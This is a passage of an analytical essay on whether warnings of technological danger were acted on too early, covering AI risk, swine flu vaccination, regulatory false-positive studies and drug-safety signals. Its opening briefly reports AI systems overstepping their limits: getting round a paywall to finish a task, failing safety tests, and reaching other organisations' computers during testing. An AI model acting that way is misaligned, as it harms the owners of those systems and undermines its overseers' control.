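Ng told his interviewer that researchers saw no path to sentience, but a program does not have to be sentient or evil to get around a paywall to finish its task. His claim that the danger was distant was wrong for AI systems that exceed their instructions, because companies were dealing with that problem within 11 years. A defender of Ng could fairly reply that he meant a machine able to threaten humanity, and nobody has built one. But few people at the leading companies still treat such a machine as a problem for later centuries. OpenAI reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,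 has called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including the possibility that AI will improve itself.

Two of the features Berger noticed are also weaker than in 2015. Tests like the ones GPT-6.1 Astra failed give researchers some feedback before a disaster, although they can catch only the behaviour they are designed to detect. Experts have also become more concerned. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too.

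### How bad it could be

Experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, also led by Grace, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. These are high probabilities for such an outcome, but researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. That same year, Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

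The incidents of 2026 don't settle whether the danger is too small to deserve early work. A sceptic can point out that the companies found the faults and that little harm resulted, as happens with ordinary software. Someone more worried can answer that the same tendencies would do much more damage in a more capable system with wider access. Knowing whether such behaviour becomes rarer as models improve would help. GPT-6.1 Astra is one sign that it doesn't always, since it was worse than the previous model in two important respects.

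### The case for holding back now

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best current argument against drastic action in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, because companies must turn new methods into products and other organisations must then reorganise their work to use them. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to notice problems and correct them.

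Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because this would concentrate power and leave society more dependent on those developers' safeguards. They want governments to build resilience instead, through measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They also support research to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Their claim that restrictions are premature is therefore compatible with plenty of early work.

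Slow adoption gives less protection against a model that causes trouble before anyone adopts it. The actions Anthropic reported happened during its own tests and internal use, but they still reached other organisations' computers. The essay's argument is stronger for harms that need wide use, such as job losses, than for harms that can start inside an AI company.

Some American politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this provision by 99 votes to 1. That December President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters mostly argued that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies and help China. This is a reasonable argument for a single national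 law, but a weak reason to block state laws before Congress has passed one.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, had called in 2024 for a "learning period moratorium" on AI rules, a phrase also used for the ban on spaceflight safety rules. Ten years is a long time in AI. A ten-year moratorium that began when Ng gave his interview in 2015 would have lasted until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

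The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, describes two partial solutions to the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting too long. Governments and companies can agree in advance which new evidence will trigger which precautions, or developers can be responsible for showing that a model is safe before they release it.

A ten-year ban on state rules would stay in force whatever researchers discovered. The claim that all such rules are premature was wrong about disclosure rules, which impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. Whether licensing or a halt to development would be premature is unresolved, because either could do great harm if the danger is small but might be essential if it is large.

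OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can demand evidence of safety before release and act on the result. But OpenAI chose the standard and could lower it, much as Kehoe's promise to stop selling leaded petrol depended on what the industry accepted as proof. OpenAI now says it will advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Such approaches would be more reliable than one company's judgement if they specified measurements that outsiders could check.

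## How often the claim proved right

The histories of leaded petrol and recombinant DNA show that claims that it is too early to act can turn out wrong or right. Learning how often they are right requires counting cases. The best-known attempt was a count of the opposite mistake, regulating a danger that doesn't exist. If officials often make that mistake, people who ask them to wait must often be right.

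### The 88 cases

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and found the critics right in only four. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner in *Late lessons from early warnings*, explains that the editors of the first volume had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones.

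A case counted as a regulatory false positive if it met two conditions. First, the authorities had suspected that an activity was risky and had taken measures to reduce the risk, such as bans, restrictions or warning labels. A decision to do more research did not count as a measure. Second, later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

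The researchers searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few books supplied most of the cases. The chapter's list cites one 1998 booklet from the American Council on Science and Health for 28 cases. For each case, the researchers looked for a recent international review of the science, and used national reviews or individual studies if there was none.

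| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, corn blight |

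The critics' lists of supposed false alarms were often poor. They included global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, both of which the study classed as real risks. In the "too narrow" cases, critics had dismissed one danger and overlooked another. For example, some defended nuclear power by pointing to the low risk for people living near the plants but said little about radioactive waste.

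Nitrites are an example of a trade-off in the study's sense. They protect meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but can also form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add an ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing substances. This looks more like a cheap and successful fix than the baseless scare critics called it.

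Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced" and should not stop officials from taking warranted precautions. They also suspect that some companies spread stories of over-regulation to discourage new rules.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

The most expensive of the four false positives began at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. In January 1976, many recruits fell ill after returning from the holidays to crowded quarters and bitterly cold weather. Many had an ordinary strain of flu, but laboratories found a new strain in samples from five soldiers, one of whom died on 4 February. The new strain resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people.

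Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, count 13 known patients, all aged 17 to 21. The nine whom investigators interviewed had not been near pigs, so the virus was spreading from person to person. Blood tests suggested that it had infected about 230 trainees. One patient died, which is 8 per cent of the known patients but only about 0.4 per cent of the estimated infections. The last known patient entered hospital on 9 February, and nobody found the virus outside the base.

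On 10 March the committee that advised the US government on vaccines met to decide what to do. Its members had several reasons to worry:

- People under about 50 had no immunity to the new strain.
- As far as anyone knew, every new strain had gone on to cause a major epidemic.
- One theory held that big epidemics came about every 11 years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which made the next one due by about 1979.
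- For the first time, scientists had found a new strain early enough to make vaccine for everyone before the next flu season.

They also had little time. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for months. David Sencer was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which would run the programme.

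*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) is an investigation of the decision, written for the next health secretary. Its chapter *Sencer Decides* reports that most committee members privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but did not compare their estimates at the meeting. Those odds were high enough to justify substantial spending. The programme had a budget of about $135 million, and the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination prevented half of such a loss, the programme would pay for itself when the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 4 to 7 per cent.

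This calculation treats making the vaccine and giving it to people as one decision. Russell Alexander, a public health specialist at the University of Washington, wanted to separate them. He asked at what point in the preparations and the course of the disease the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

CDC staff had discussed stockpiling the day before and rejected it. They reasoned that the vaccine took two weeks to give protection, while flu makes people ill within days and travellers could carry it across the country by plane. They had the precedent of 1957, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before large outbreaks began. Officials also feared blame, and one warned Sencer how it would sound if people died after the government "made the vaccine" and "put it in the refrigerator".

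Sencer asked the government to decide on manufacture and mass vaccination together, within two weeks. President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that he wanted enough vaccine for every American. Later evidence did not change the plan, including a British study in which six volunteers received the virus and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims, which made many people think something was wrong with the vaccine.

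More than 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme on 16 December. The new swine flu strain had killed one soldier and had not returned, but doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. A later review by the National Academies found that the evidence favoured the vaccine as a cause. Vaccinated adults were 9.5 times as likely as others to develop the disease, according to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?*. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* puts the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people, which implies at least 400 extra cases. A trade article, *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*, gives a reported total of 25 deaths.

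The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and states and cities spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. Neustadt and Fineberg also describe a loss of trust in health authorities. But the programme led to a national system for detecting disease outbreaks and a much better understanding of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

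Sencer and Millar still think that overreacting is the better mistake when lives are at stake, but they accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who pressed for immediate vaccination, also defends his position in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. They have a point about the size of the risks. The vaccine killed about one in 1.7 million recipients (25 deaths among some 43 million people), while the 1957 pandemic killed roughly one in 2,500 Americans, or about 70,000 people.

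But Alexander was right that mass vaccination was premature. Neustadt and Fineberg largely agree in their chapter *Reflections*, arguing that only manufacture had a tight deadline and that the government could have tied vaccination to a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They report that some sceptical state officials said they could have vaccinated people within two months of such an outbreak. Stockpiling would still have been a gamble, since two months is a long time in a flu epidemic. But it would have kept most of the protection, and it would have avoided the injuries if the virus never came back.

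### Saccharin, irradiated food and corn blight

In 1977 the United States required warning labels on products containing saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think the mechanism doesn't operate in people, and the government has dropped the requirement. Hansen and Tickner point out that officials in 1977 could not have known this. The label was also a fairly mild measure, since people could still buy saccharin.

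Irradiation kills bacteria and insects in food. US officials approved it for canned bacon in 1963, but withdrew approval in 1968 after studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They did not approve new uses until the 1980s, after a 1981 review by the World Health Organization found the food safe at ordinary doses. The delay may have led to some avoidable food poisoning. One estimate put the savings from irradiating a tenth of American poultry at up to $50 million a year. But many shoppers did not want irradiated food, so earlier approval might have made little difference.

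The third case is southern corn leaf blight, a disease that badly damaged the American corn crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected another disaster in 1971 and arranged for farmers to plant more corn. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

These cases fit the definition loosely. Two of the four false positives, swine flu and corn blight, are natural diseases, not technologies. Hansen and Tickner also judged irradiation only by its safety for consumers, because they could not rule out a danger to workers. Under the rule they applied to nuclear power, they could have put irradiation in the category "too narrow a definition of risk", leaving three false positives.

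### The Apollo quarantine

Another false alarm, from spaceflight, is missing from the list of 88. In the 1960s scientists advising NASA thought life on the Moon was very unlikely but could not rule it out, and nobody on Earth would have had immunity to a lunar germ. NASA therefore isolated the Apollo 11 crew until 21 days after they left the Moon in July 1969, first in a converted trailer and then in a purpose-built laboratory in Houston. Scientists injected Moon dust into mice and exposed quail, fish, insects and plants to it, and found no sign of infection.

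NASA repeated the quarantine for the crews of Apollo 12 and Apollo 14, then ended it before Apollo 15 flew in 1971. The Moon is lifeless, so the suspected danger did not exist. The quarantine cost little compared with the missions, and NASA dropped it quickly once it had evidence. But it would probably have failed to contain a real lunar germ, because the capsule vented air during its descent and a diver opened the hatch in the open ocean.

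NASA had issued a formal regulation for the quarantine, so the case seems to meet both of Hansen and Tickner's tests. They searched for measures that critics had attacked as needless, but few people have complained about the quarantine.

### What four in 88 means

Of the 88 examples that critics cited, four (4.5 per cent) met the study's strict test. This figure does not measure how often precautions turn out to be needless, because it depends on which cases critics chose to write about. Suppose governments had taken 1,000 precautions, 300 of them needless, and critics had written about four of the needless ones and 84 of the rest. The study would have found four in 88, just as it would have if only four of the 1,000 had been needless and critics had written about all four.

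The result also depends on which cases belong in the count:

| Cases counted | False positives | Total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Without unresolved and unregulated cases | 4 | 45 | 8.9% |
| Real risks and false positives only | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
| Without unregulated cases, if every unresolved case proves false | 36 | 77 | 46.8% |

The last row rests on an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the result depends on the unresolved cases. There are many of these partly because it is hard to show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer in people. A case can therefore stay unresolved for decades even if critics were probably right about it. The 32 unresolved cases include claims that nightlights cause leukaemia and that fizzy drinks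 cause oesophageal cancer.

Leaving out alarms that didn't lead to regulation makes sense in a study of regulation, but those are the cases in which officials waited. The alarm about the MMR vaccine began in 1998 with a study of 12 children. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and much larger studies then found no link with autism. Refusing to restrict the vaccine was right, so this case should count in favour of waiting. Other alarms that didn't lead to regulation, such as the one about asbestos in hair dryers, were better founded.

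In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to count but argued that the study put many very uncertain risks in its "real risk" category. He complained that it treated deliberately cautious official assumptions as facts and statistical associations as proof of cause. It also treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. With criteria like these, he wrote, even a risk that doesn't exist could be labelled real.

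Some of the labels look doubtful. The study lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. It also lists homocysteine, a substance in the blood linked to heart disease, but in most trials, lowering it with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks. Cox's objection is much weaker for second-hand smoke, the ozone layer and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. If half of the 28 real risks were actually unresolved, the second row of the table would become four in 31, or 13 per cent. If half were false alarms, it would be 18 in 45, or 40 per cent.

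Hansen and colleagues replied to Cox in the same issue of the journal. The 2013 chapter keeps the same four cases but acknowledges that the classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might get different numbers. It lists every case so that they can do their own classification. A critic writing for the Cambridge Network, a British business association, later called the agency's 2013 report "highly political" and noted that most cases did not qualify under the authors' own definition.

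Even a perfect count of past regulation would not settle whether officials should act earlier. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives are rare partly because agencies demand so much evidence before they act. If so, agencies that demanded less evidence would catch more real dangers but also make more needless rules, and the low rate of false positives so far doesn't show how many more.

The study establishes that the best-known lists of needless regulation are unreliable, so anyone who cites a case from them as proof that precaution goes too far should check it first. The study doesn't support the broader claim that false positives are rare compared with missed warnings, because nobody counted either in a fair sample.

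### Why false alarms are undercounted

The European Environment Agency's two casebooks cannot show how often warnings prove right, because they are not a representative sample of warnings. They mostly cover warnings that nobody acted on. By the agency's count, only five of the 34 case studies describe precautionary action, such as France's 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho.

Some defences of precaution still rely on comparing the number of past cases on each side. A review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a historical argument that sets numerous cases of too little precaution against relatively few of too much. The numerous cases are good evidence that neglecting warnings can be disastrous, but the difference in number is weak evidence about how often warnings are true.

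Forgotten false alarms can make warnings seem much more reliable than they were. Suppose experts give 1,000 warnings, of which 200 are true, and historians later write about half of the true ones but only 2 per cent of the false ones. The histories would then cover 100 true warnings and 16 false ones. A reader would conclude that 86 per cent of warnings are true, when the real figure is 20 per cent.

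The swine flu false alarm is remembered because it cost a lot of money and injured people. A cheap false alarm, or one that officials ignored, leaves historians little evidence. Critics of regulation look hard for needless rules, so those are probably forgotten less often than other false alarms. Historians can also overcount false alarms, because successful prevention can make a real danger look like one, as may have happened with some of the repairs for the year 2000 problem.

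### Scores for 30 claims

The table scores 30 claims that action was premature, on technologies from leaded petrol to AI. Some dangers appear more than once because people called different responses to them premature.

| Subject | What people said was premature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | public research, 1922 | wrong |
| Leaded petrol | restrictions on sale, 1925 | wrong |
| CFCs | limits on production, from 1974 | wrong |
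| PFAS | restrictions on PFOA and PFOS | wrong |
| PFAS | restrictions on the whole family | unresolved |
| Climate | far-reaching action, 1979 to 1983 | partly right |
| Climate | steep early cuts, from 1996 | partly right |
| Climate | limits on emissions, 1997 and 2001 | wrong |
| Orbital debris | research, 1970s | wrong |
| Orbital debris | expensive prevention, 1970s | partly right |
| Orbital debris | removing dead objects now | unresolved |
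| Internet | encryption, 1970s | partly right |
| Internet | emergency planning before the 1988 worm | wrong |
| Internet | secure routing | wrong |
| Computer viruses | a research grant, 1987 | unresolved |
| Commercial software | security before release, 1990s | wrong |
| Year 2000 problem | repairs before the 1990s | partly right |
| DES | a longer key, 1976 | partly right |
| Public-key encryption | replacing it now | unresolved |
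| Recombinant DNA | strict limits on research, 1975 | right |
| Recombinant DNA | discussing weapons, 1975 | unresolved |
| Embryo editing | limits on pregnancies, 2015 | wrong |
| Embryo editing | a halt to laboratory work, 2015 | right |
| Mirror life | limits on research | unresolved |
| Space passengers | safety rules, 2012 and 2015 | right |
| Space passengers | safety rules since 2023 | unresolved |
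| AI | safety research, 2015 | partly right |
| AI | disclosure rules | wrong |
| AI | licensing or a halt to development | unresolved |
| Swine flu | mass vaccination, 1976 | right |

Four claims were right, seven partly right and eleven wrong, while eight are unresolved. Half of the 22 settled claims were wrong, but that is weak evidence about whether the next one will be. Most documents about such claims come from lawsuits, inquiries and historians, which concentrate on failures. Leaded petrol and CFCs, for example, are in the table because they became famous disasters or near-disasters.

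People who correctly doubted a false alarm are also harder to find. The table leaves out the Apollo quarantine, the saccharin labels, the ban on irradiated bacon and the fear of global cooling because it covers only people who said on record that action was premature. Adding these four cases as if someone had said so would double the number of claims scored as right.

Small choices also affect the total. Counting leaded petrol as one claim would reduce the number of claims scored as wrong to ten. Reasonable people could disagree with several of the scores, particularly those marked partly right.

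### A study that would give a real rate

A better study would start from records made before anyone knew the outcome. US agencies publish proposed rules and invite comments, and companies often reply that a rule is premature. Those replies stay on file whether or not the danger turns out to be real. Researchers could list every such reply from, say, 1970 to 1990 and draw 200 at random. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to this than Hansen and colleagues did, because he began with warnings from 1948 to 1971 instead of complaints about regulation.

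The researchers would then need two separate teams. One would read only documents from the time and record the suspected danger, the reason for waiting and the strength of the evidence. The other would judge what happened over the next 30 years without knowing who had asked for the delay. It would decide whether the danger was real and whether earlier action would have prevented harm. The second judgement is harder, but comparing places that acted at different times would sometimes help. The researchers should keep unresolved cases in the results and report two rates, one counting them all as real dangers and the other counting them all as false alarms.

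With 200 cases, a finding that 30 per cent of the claims were right would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Comments on proposed rules would not cover refusals to pay for research, so the researchers would need a second sample, perhaps of rejected grant applications. Warnings that companies kept secret would still be missing, because those usually come out only after harm has led to a lawsuit.

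The rate would be most useful for common kinds of danger, such as new chemicals, because a sample of 200 might not contain any threat on the scale of a pandemic. Anyone using the rate would also need to consider the size of the losses. If nine warnings in ten are false and heeding each false one costs $1 million, heeding all ten is still worthwhile if the true one prevents $100 million of harm.

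## Early signs that separated real dangers from false alarms

Counting how many past warnings came true gives the same odds for every new warning. Someone deciding how to respond to a particular warning also wants to know whether it resembles the ones that came true. Few researchers have studied this, and most of the careful work is about medicines.

### Mazur's health warnings

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Mazur asked how people can tell early on how seriously to take a new warning. He took his cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, whose team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology worried part of the public. Lawless chose 45 to study in detail. He wanted a representative sample, but the team followed no strict criteria and left out routine accidents and workplace hazards.

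Mazur used 31 of Lawless's cases, all health warnings from 1948 to 1971. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, an announcement from the research institute that published Mazur's book, mentions thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays and monosodium glutamate among them. Because Mazur started from someone else's list, he had less chance to pick cases that suited his conclusions. The cases were also old enough that he could check each warning against about 30 years of later research.

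According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the institute's own magazine, 18 of the warnings were true and 13 were false. That is 58 per cent, but with so few cases the margin of error would run from about 41 to 74 per cent even if Lawless had chosen at random. Mazur also compared the features of the true and false warnings:

- Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizens' groups.
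- A warning was more likely to be true if it appeared on its own than if the news was already full of other health threats.
- Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were no more or less likely to be true.

The finding about scientific sources could depend on a few judgements about which warnings were true. Suppose 12 of 15 warnings from scientists were true, and 6 of 16 from everyone else. These figures are invented, but they fit the published results. The scientists would have been right 80 per cent of the time and the others 38 per cent. If another judge changed two of the scientists' warnings to false and two of the others' to true, the rates would be 67 and 50 per cent. Judges could easily differ that much, and Hansen and Tickner complain that books on false alarms, including Mazur's, often don't state their criteria clearly.

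Mazur's rules also work badly for the most influential warning of the period, Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring*, about DDT. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen. The public was already anxious after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. But Carson was right that DDT was harming wildlife. Sutcliffe argues that early warnings often come from unexpected people, whom companies and governments may not take seriously. Officials who favoured established institutions would miss some of these warnings, though they would also investigate far fewer baseless ones.

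A reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor (2018) thought Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who wrote the book *Warnings*, were better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained how they did it.

### Tests on drug reactions

Drug safety provides many more cases, because doctors regularly report suspected side effects and researchers can later check whether the drug was responsible. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) revisited reports of new side effects that four leading medical journals had published in 1963. Forty-seven of those reports described one or a few patients.

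Venning found 28 of these reports convincing from the start. In some, the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again. In others it happened immediately, or followed from what doctors already knew about the drug. The other 19 reports had no such support, and after 18 years researchers had confirmed only seven of them.

Venning's study shows that poorly supported reports are often false alarms, since only 7 of 19 proved correct. It does not show how reliable well-supported reports are, because Venning accepted all 28 of them for meeting the criteria and did not test them separately. One of the 28 linked the drug phenoxypropazine to liver damage. It was convincing because five chemically related drugs had also damaged the liver, but phenoxypropazine then left the market, so nobody could check.

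A poorly supported report can still matter a great deal. Researchers later confirmed seven such reports, including one that oral contraceptives could cause heart attacks. That link took 13 years to win general acceptance. Some of the 12 unconfirmed reactions may also be real but extremely rare.

*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examines 172 possible side effects that a European Union safety committee assessed between 2012 and 2016. The committee changed the official product information in 101 cases and closed the other 71 without action. The table shows how often the committee made a change when a feature was present or absent.

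| Feature | Changes when present | Changes when absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| A plausible mechanism | 74 of 102 (73%) | 27 of 70 (39%) |
| Three or more kinds of evidence | 18 of 20 (90%) | 83 of 152 (55%) |
| Reaction returned when a patient restarted the drug | 34 of 52 (65%) | 67 of 120 (56%) |
| Related drugs have the same side effect | 14 of 21 (67%) | 87 of 151 (58%) |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be chance. Mechanism and variety of evidence look more useful, but the outcome here is a committee's decision. The committee considered mechanism when making it, which accounts for part of the association between mechanism and outcome. For example, one argument against a suspected link between two arthritis drugs and brain tumours was that the drug molecules were probably too large to get into the brain.

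A fairer test is to choose the signs in advance and then apply them to new cases. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017) did this in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, using reports from the World Health Organization's database of side effects. Their program ranks each pair of a drug and a suspected reaction by several features, including how complete and recent the reports are and how many countries they come from. Staff examined 194 pairs, starting with the highest ranked, and experts judged six (3.1 per cent) worth a formal warning. An older method, which looked only for reactions that people reported unusually often, had led to 19 warnings from 1,592 pairs (1.2 per cent).

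The staff and their working methods had also changed between the two periods, so the program may not explain all of the improvement. Even with the better method, about 97 per cent of the pairs staff examined led to no new warning. The signs helped staff decide what to examine first, but an expert still had to look at each case.

### Public concern

Investigations of suspected cancer clusters provide a large test of whether public concern is a sign of real danger. People often ask officials to investigate what seems to be an unusual number of cancer cases in their neighbourhood. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) collected 428 such investigations from 1990 to 2011, covering 567 types or groups of cancer that had worried residents.

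| Result | Number | Share of 567 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Investigators confirmed an increase | 72 | 13% |
| They linked the increase to a suspected exposure | 3 | 0.5% |
| They found a clear cause | 1 | 0.2% |

One reason for the low success rate is that residents notice the cases first and decide afterwards which streets and years to include. Random variation will always produce some streets with several cases, and drawing a boundary around them makes chance look like a pattern. The other clusters may still have had causes, because a neighbourhood usually has too few patients for investigators to detect a modest effect. Investigators have had more success when the patients share an occupation, as with asbestos workers who developed mesothelioma, a rare cancer.

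The level of public concern seems to be a very poor guide to whether a danger is real. Hardly anyone outside the industry worried about PFAS in the 1970s, while many parents later feared the MMR vaccine. Mazur's finding about hype also supports this. Public concern may still be a good reason to investigate, since people living with a hazard sometimes notice it first.

### Seven signs in twelve cases

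The next table checks six real dangers and six false alarms for seven possible signs. Each row is based on what someone could have found out around the date given, except that the column on private findings includes what companies knew but had not told the public. "Lasting harm" means harm that would build up or be very hard to undo if the warning were true. The trigger column also counts fixed dates, and triggers for ending a precaution.

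| Case | Known mechanism | Lasting harm | Fast-growing exposure | Direct measurement | Matching private findings | Cheap decisive test | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real dangers** | | | | | | | |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| CFCs, 1976 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| PFOA, 1970s | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | no |
| Climate, 1979 | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | no |
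| Orbital debris, 1978 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | partly | no |
| Computer viruses, 1984 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| **False alarms** | | | | | | | |
| Meteoroids, before 1967 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lunar germs, 1969 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Global cooling, 1971 | yes | partly | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | partly | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
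| Swine flu, 1976 | partly | yes | no | partly | no | partly | no |
| Saccharin, 1977 | partly | partly | yes | partly | no | no | no |

Of the signs that outsiders could have seen, a known mechanism best separated real dangers from false alarms. Five of the six real dangers had one, compared with two of the false alarms. In the case of CFCs, chemists could measure the main reactions between chlorine and ozone in a laboratory. But for recombinant bacteria to cause an epidemic, they had to escape, survive, settle in people's guts, make a working product from the foreign gene and then cause disease. If each step had an even chance, the chance of all five happening would be only about 3 per cent.

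A warning can rest on a sound mechanism and still be wrong. The scientists who warned of global cooling had part of the physics right, but the warming from greenhouse gases turned out to be stronger. A mechanism is much better evidence once people have seriously tried and failed to find something that would offset it, as Charney's group did in 1979.

Direct measurement is a surprisingly unreliable way to tell real dangers from false alarms. Faulty sensors seemed to confirm the fear of meteoroids, and measurements of illness can mislead too. *From testing to estimation* (Demetriou, Straif and Vineis, 2012) examined 509 agents that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had been unable to classify, and found potentially false links to cancer for 37 of them. The usual problems were confounding, which happens when exposed people also differ in some other way, such as smoking more, and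 errors in estimating people's exposure. These potential errors were fairly uncommon, so a measurement is still useful evidence, especially if a different method gives the same answer.

A lack of measured harm is weak evidence of safety. When the National Academy of Sciences advised on CFCs in 1976, nobody had yet measured the ozone loss that the theory predicted. Likewise, nobody had yet observed the predicted collisions between satellites in 1978.

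Fast-growing exposure does not distinguish real dangers from false alarms, because useful new technologies also spread quickly. All six real dangers had it, but so did four of the false alarms. The possibility of lasting harm does not distinguish them either. A germ from the Moon might have been impossible to contain once it escaped, but NASA could not use that to judge whether the Moon had germs.

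Private company findings that matched the warning appear in two cases of real danger and in none of the false alarms. Such findings could be a reliable sign of danger, since a company has little reason to invent evidence against its own product. But people rarely search a company's files when a danger turns out to be imaginary, so matching findings may have gone undiscovered in the false alarms. The sign would be more useful if companies had to disclose worrying results promptly.

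The availability of an easy test or a trigger for action doesn't show that a danger is real. Cohen's eight hours of programming confirmed a danger, while the mice that NASA exposed to Moon dust helped to dismiss one. If a test is easy and safe, people have good reason to wait for its result but almost no reason to refuse to run it. A trigger makes a delay easier to end, but people can set a sensible one for a false alarm or forget to set one for a real danger.

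These results are only suggestions for future research, because the table has few cases and its scores are judgements made with the outcomes already known. The swine flu warning, for example, could get "yes" for mechanism, because scientists knew that people under about 50 had no immunity. Some cases are also famous for reasons connected with the signs.

Luck could easily explain the best result. If mechanism were unrelated to whether a danger was real, it would still appear in at least five of the six real dangers about 12 per cent of the time, given that seven of the twelve cases have it. If seven independent signs each had that 12 per cent chance, at least one would look this good about 60 per cent of the time. The drug studies make mechanism somewhat more credible as a sign, but a proper test would need a method like that of Caster and colleagues, choosing the signs first and then testing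 them on cases not used to choose them.

### Support from eminent experts

Distinguished scientists supported both the recombinant DNA moratorium and the swine flu programme. Experts have also been confidently wrong in dismissing dangers, as Kehoe was about lead. So the eminence of the people giving or dismissing a warning does not separate real dangers from false alarms.

Mazur found that warnings from ordinary scientific research proved right more often than others, and some of these cases fit that rule. The swine flu programme came from government officials, and the 1974 letter was an appeal for caution with no new evidence of harm. Molina and Rowland's work on CFCs and Kessler and Cour-Palais's work on debris were research papers, and both were right. But research papers also started the fears about global cooling and the MMR vaccine, and it is easy to fit a case to the rule after learning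 how it ended.

It would help to ask experts how likely they think the danger is. Most members of the swine flu committee thought a pandemic unlikely, and Berg recalled that most of his own committee expected little or no harm. Their support for precautions suggested that they took the possibility seriously, but people could easily mistake it for a belief that disaster was likely.

### Real danger and costly delay

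The probability that a danger is real and the cost of waiting if it is real are separate questions. Suppose there is a probability p that the danger is real, and that waiting would then add a loss L. On average, waiting costs

p × L.

Signs such as a well-tested mechanism raise p. Signs such as a long replacement period raise L.

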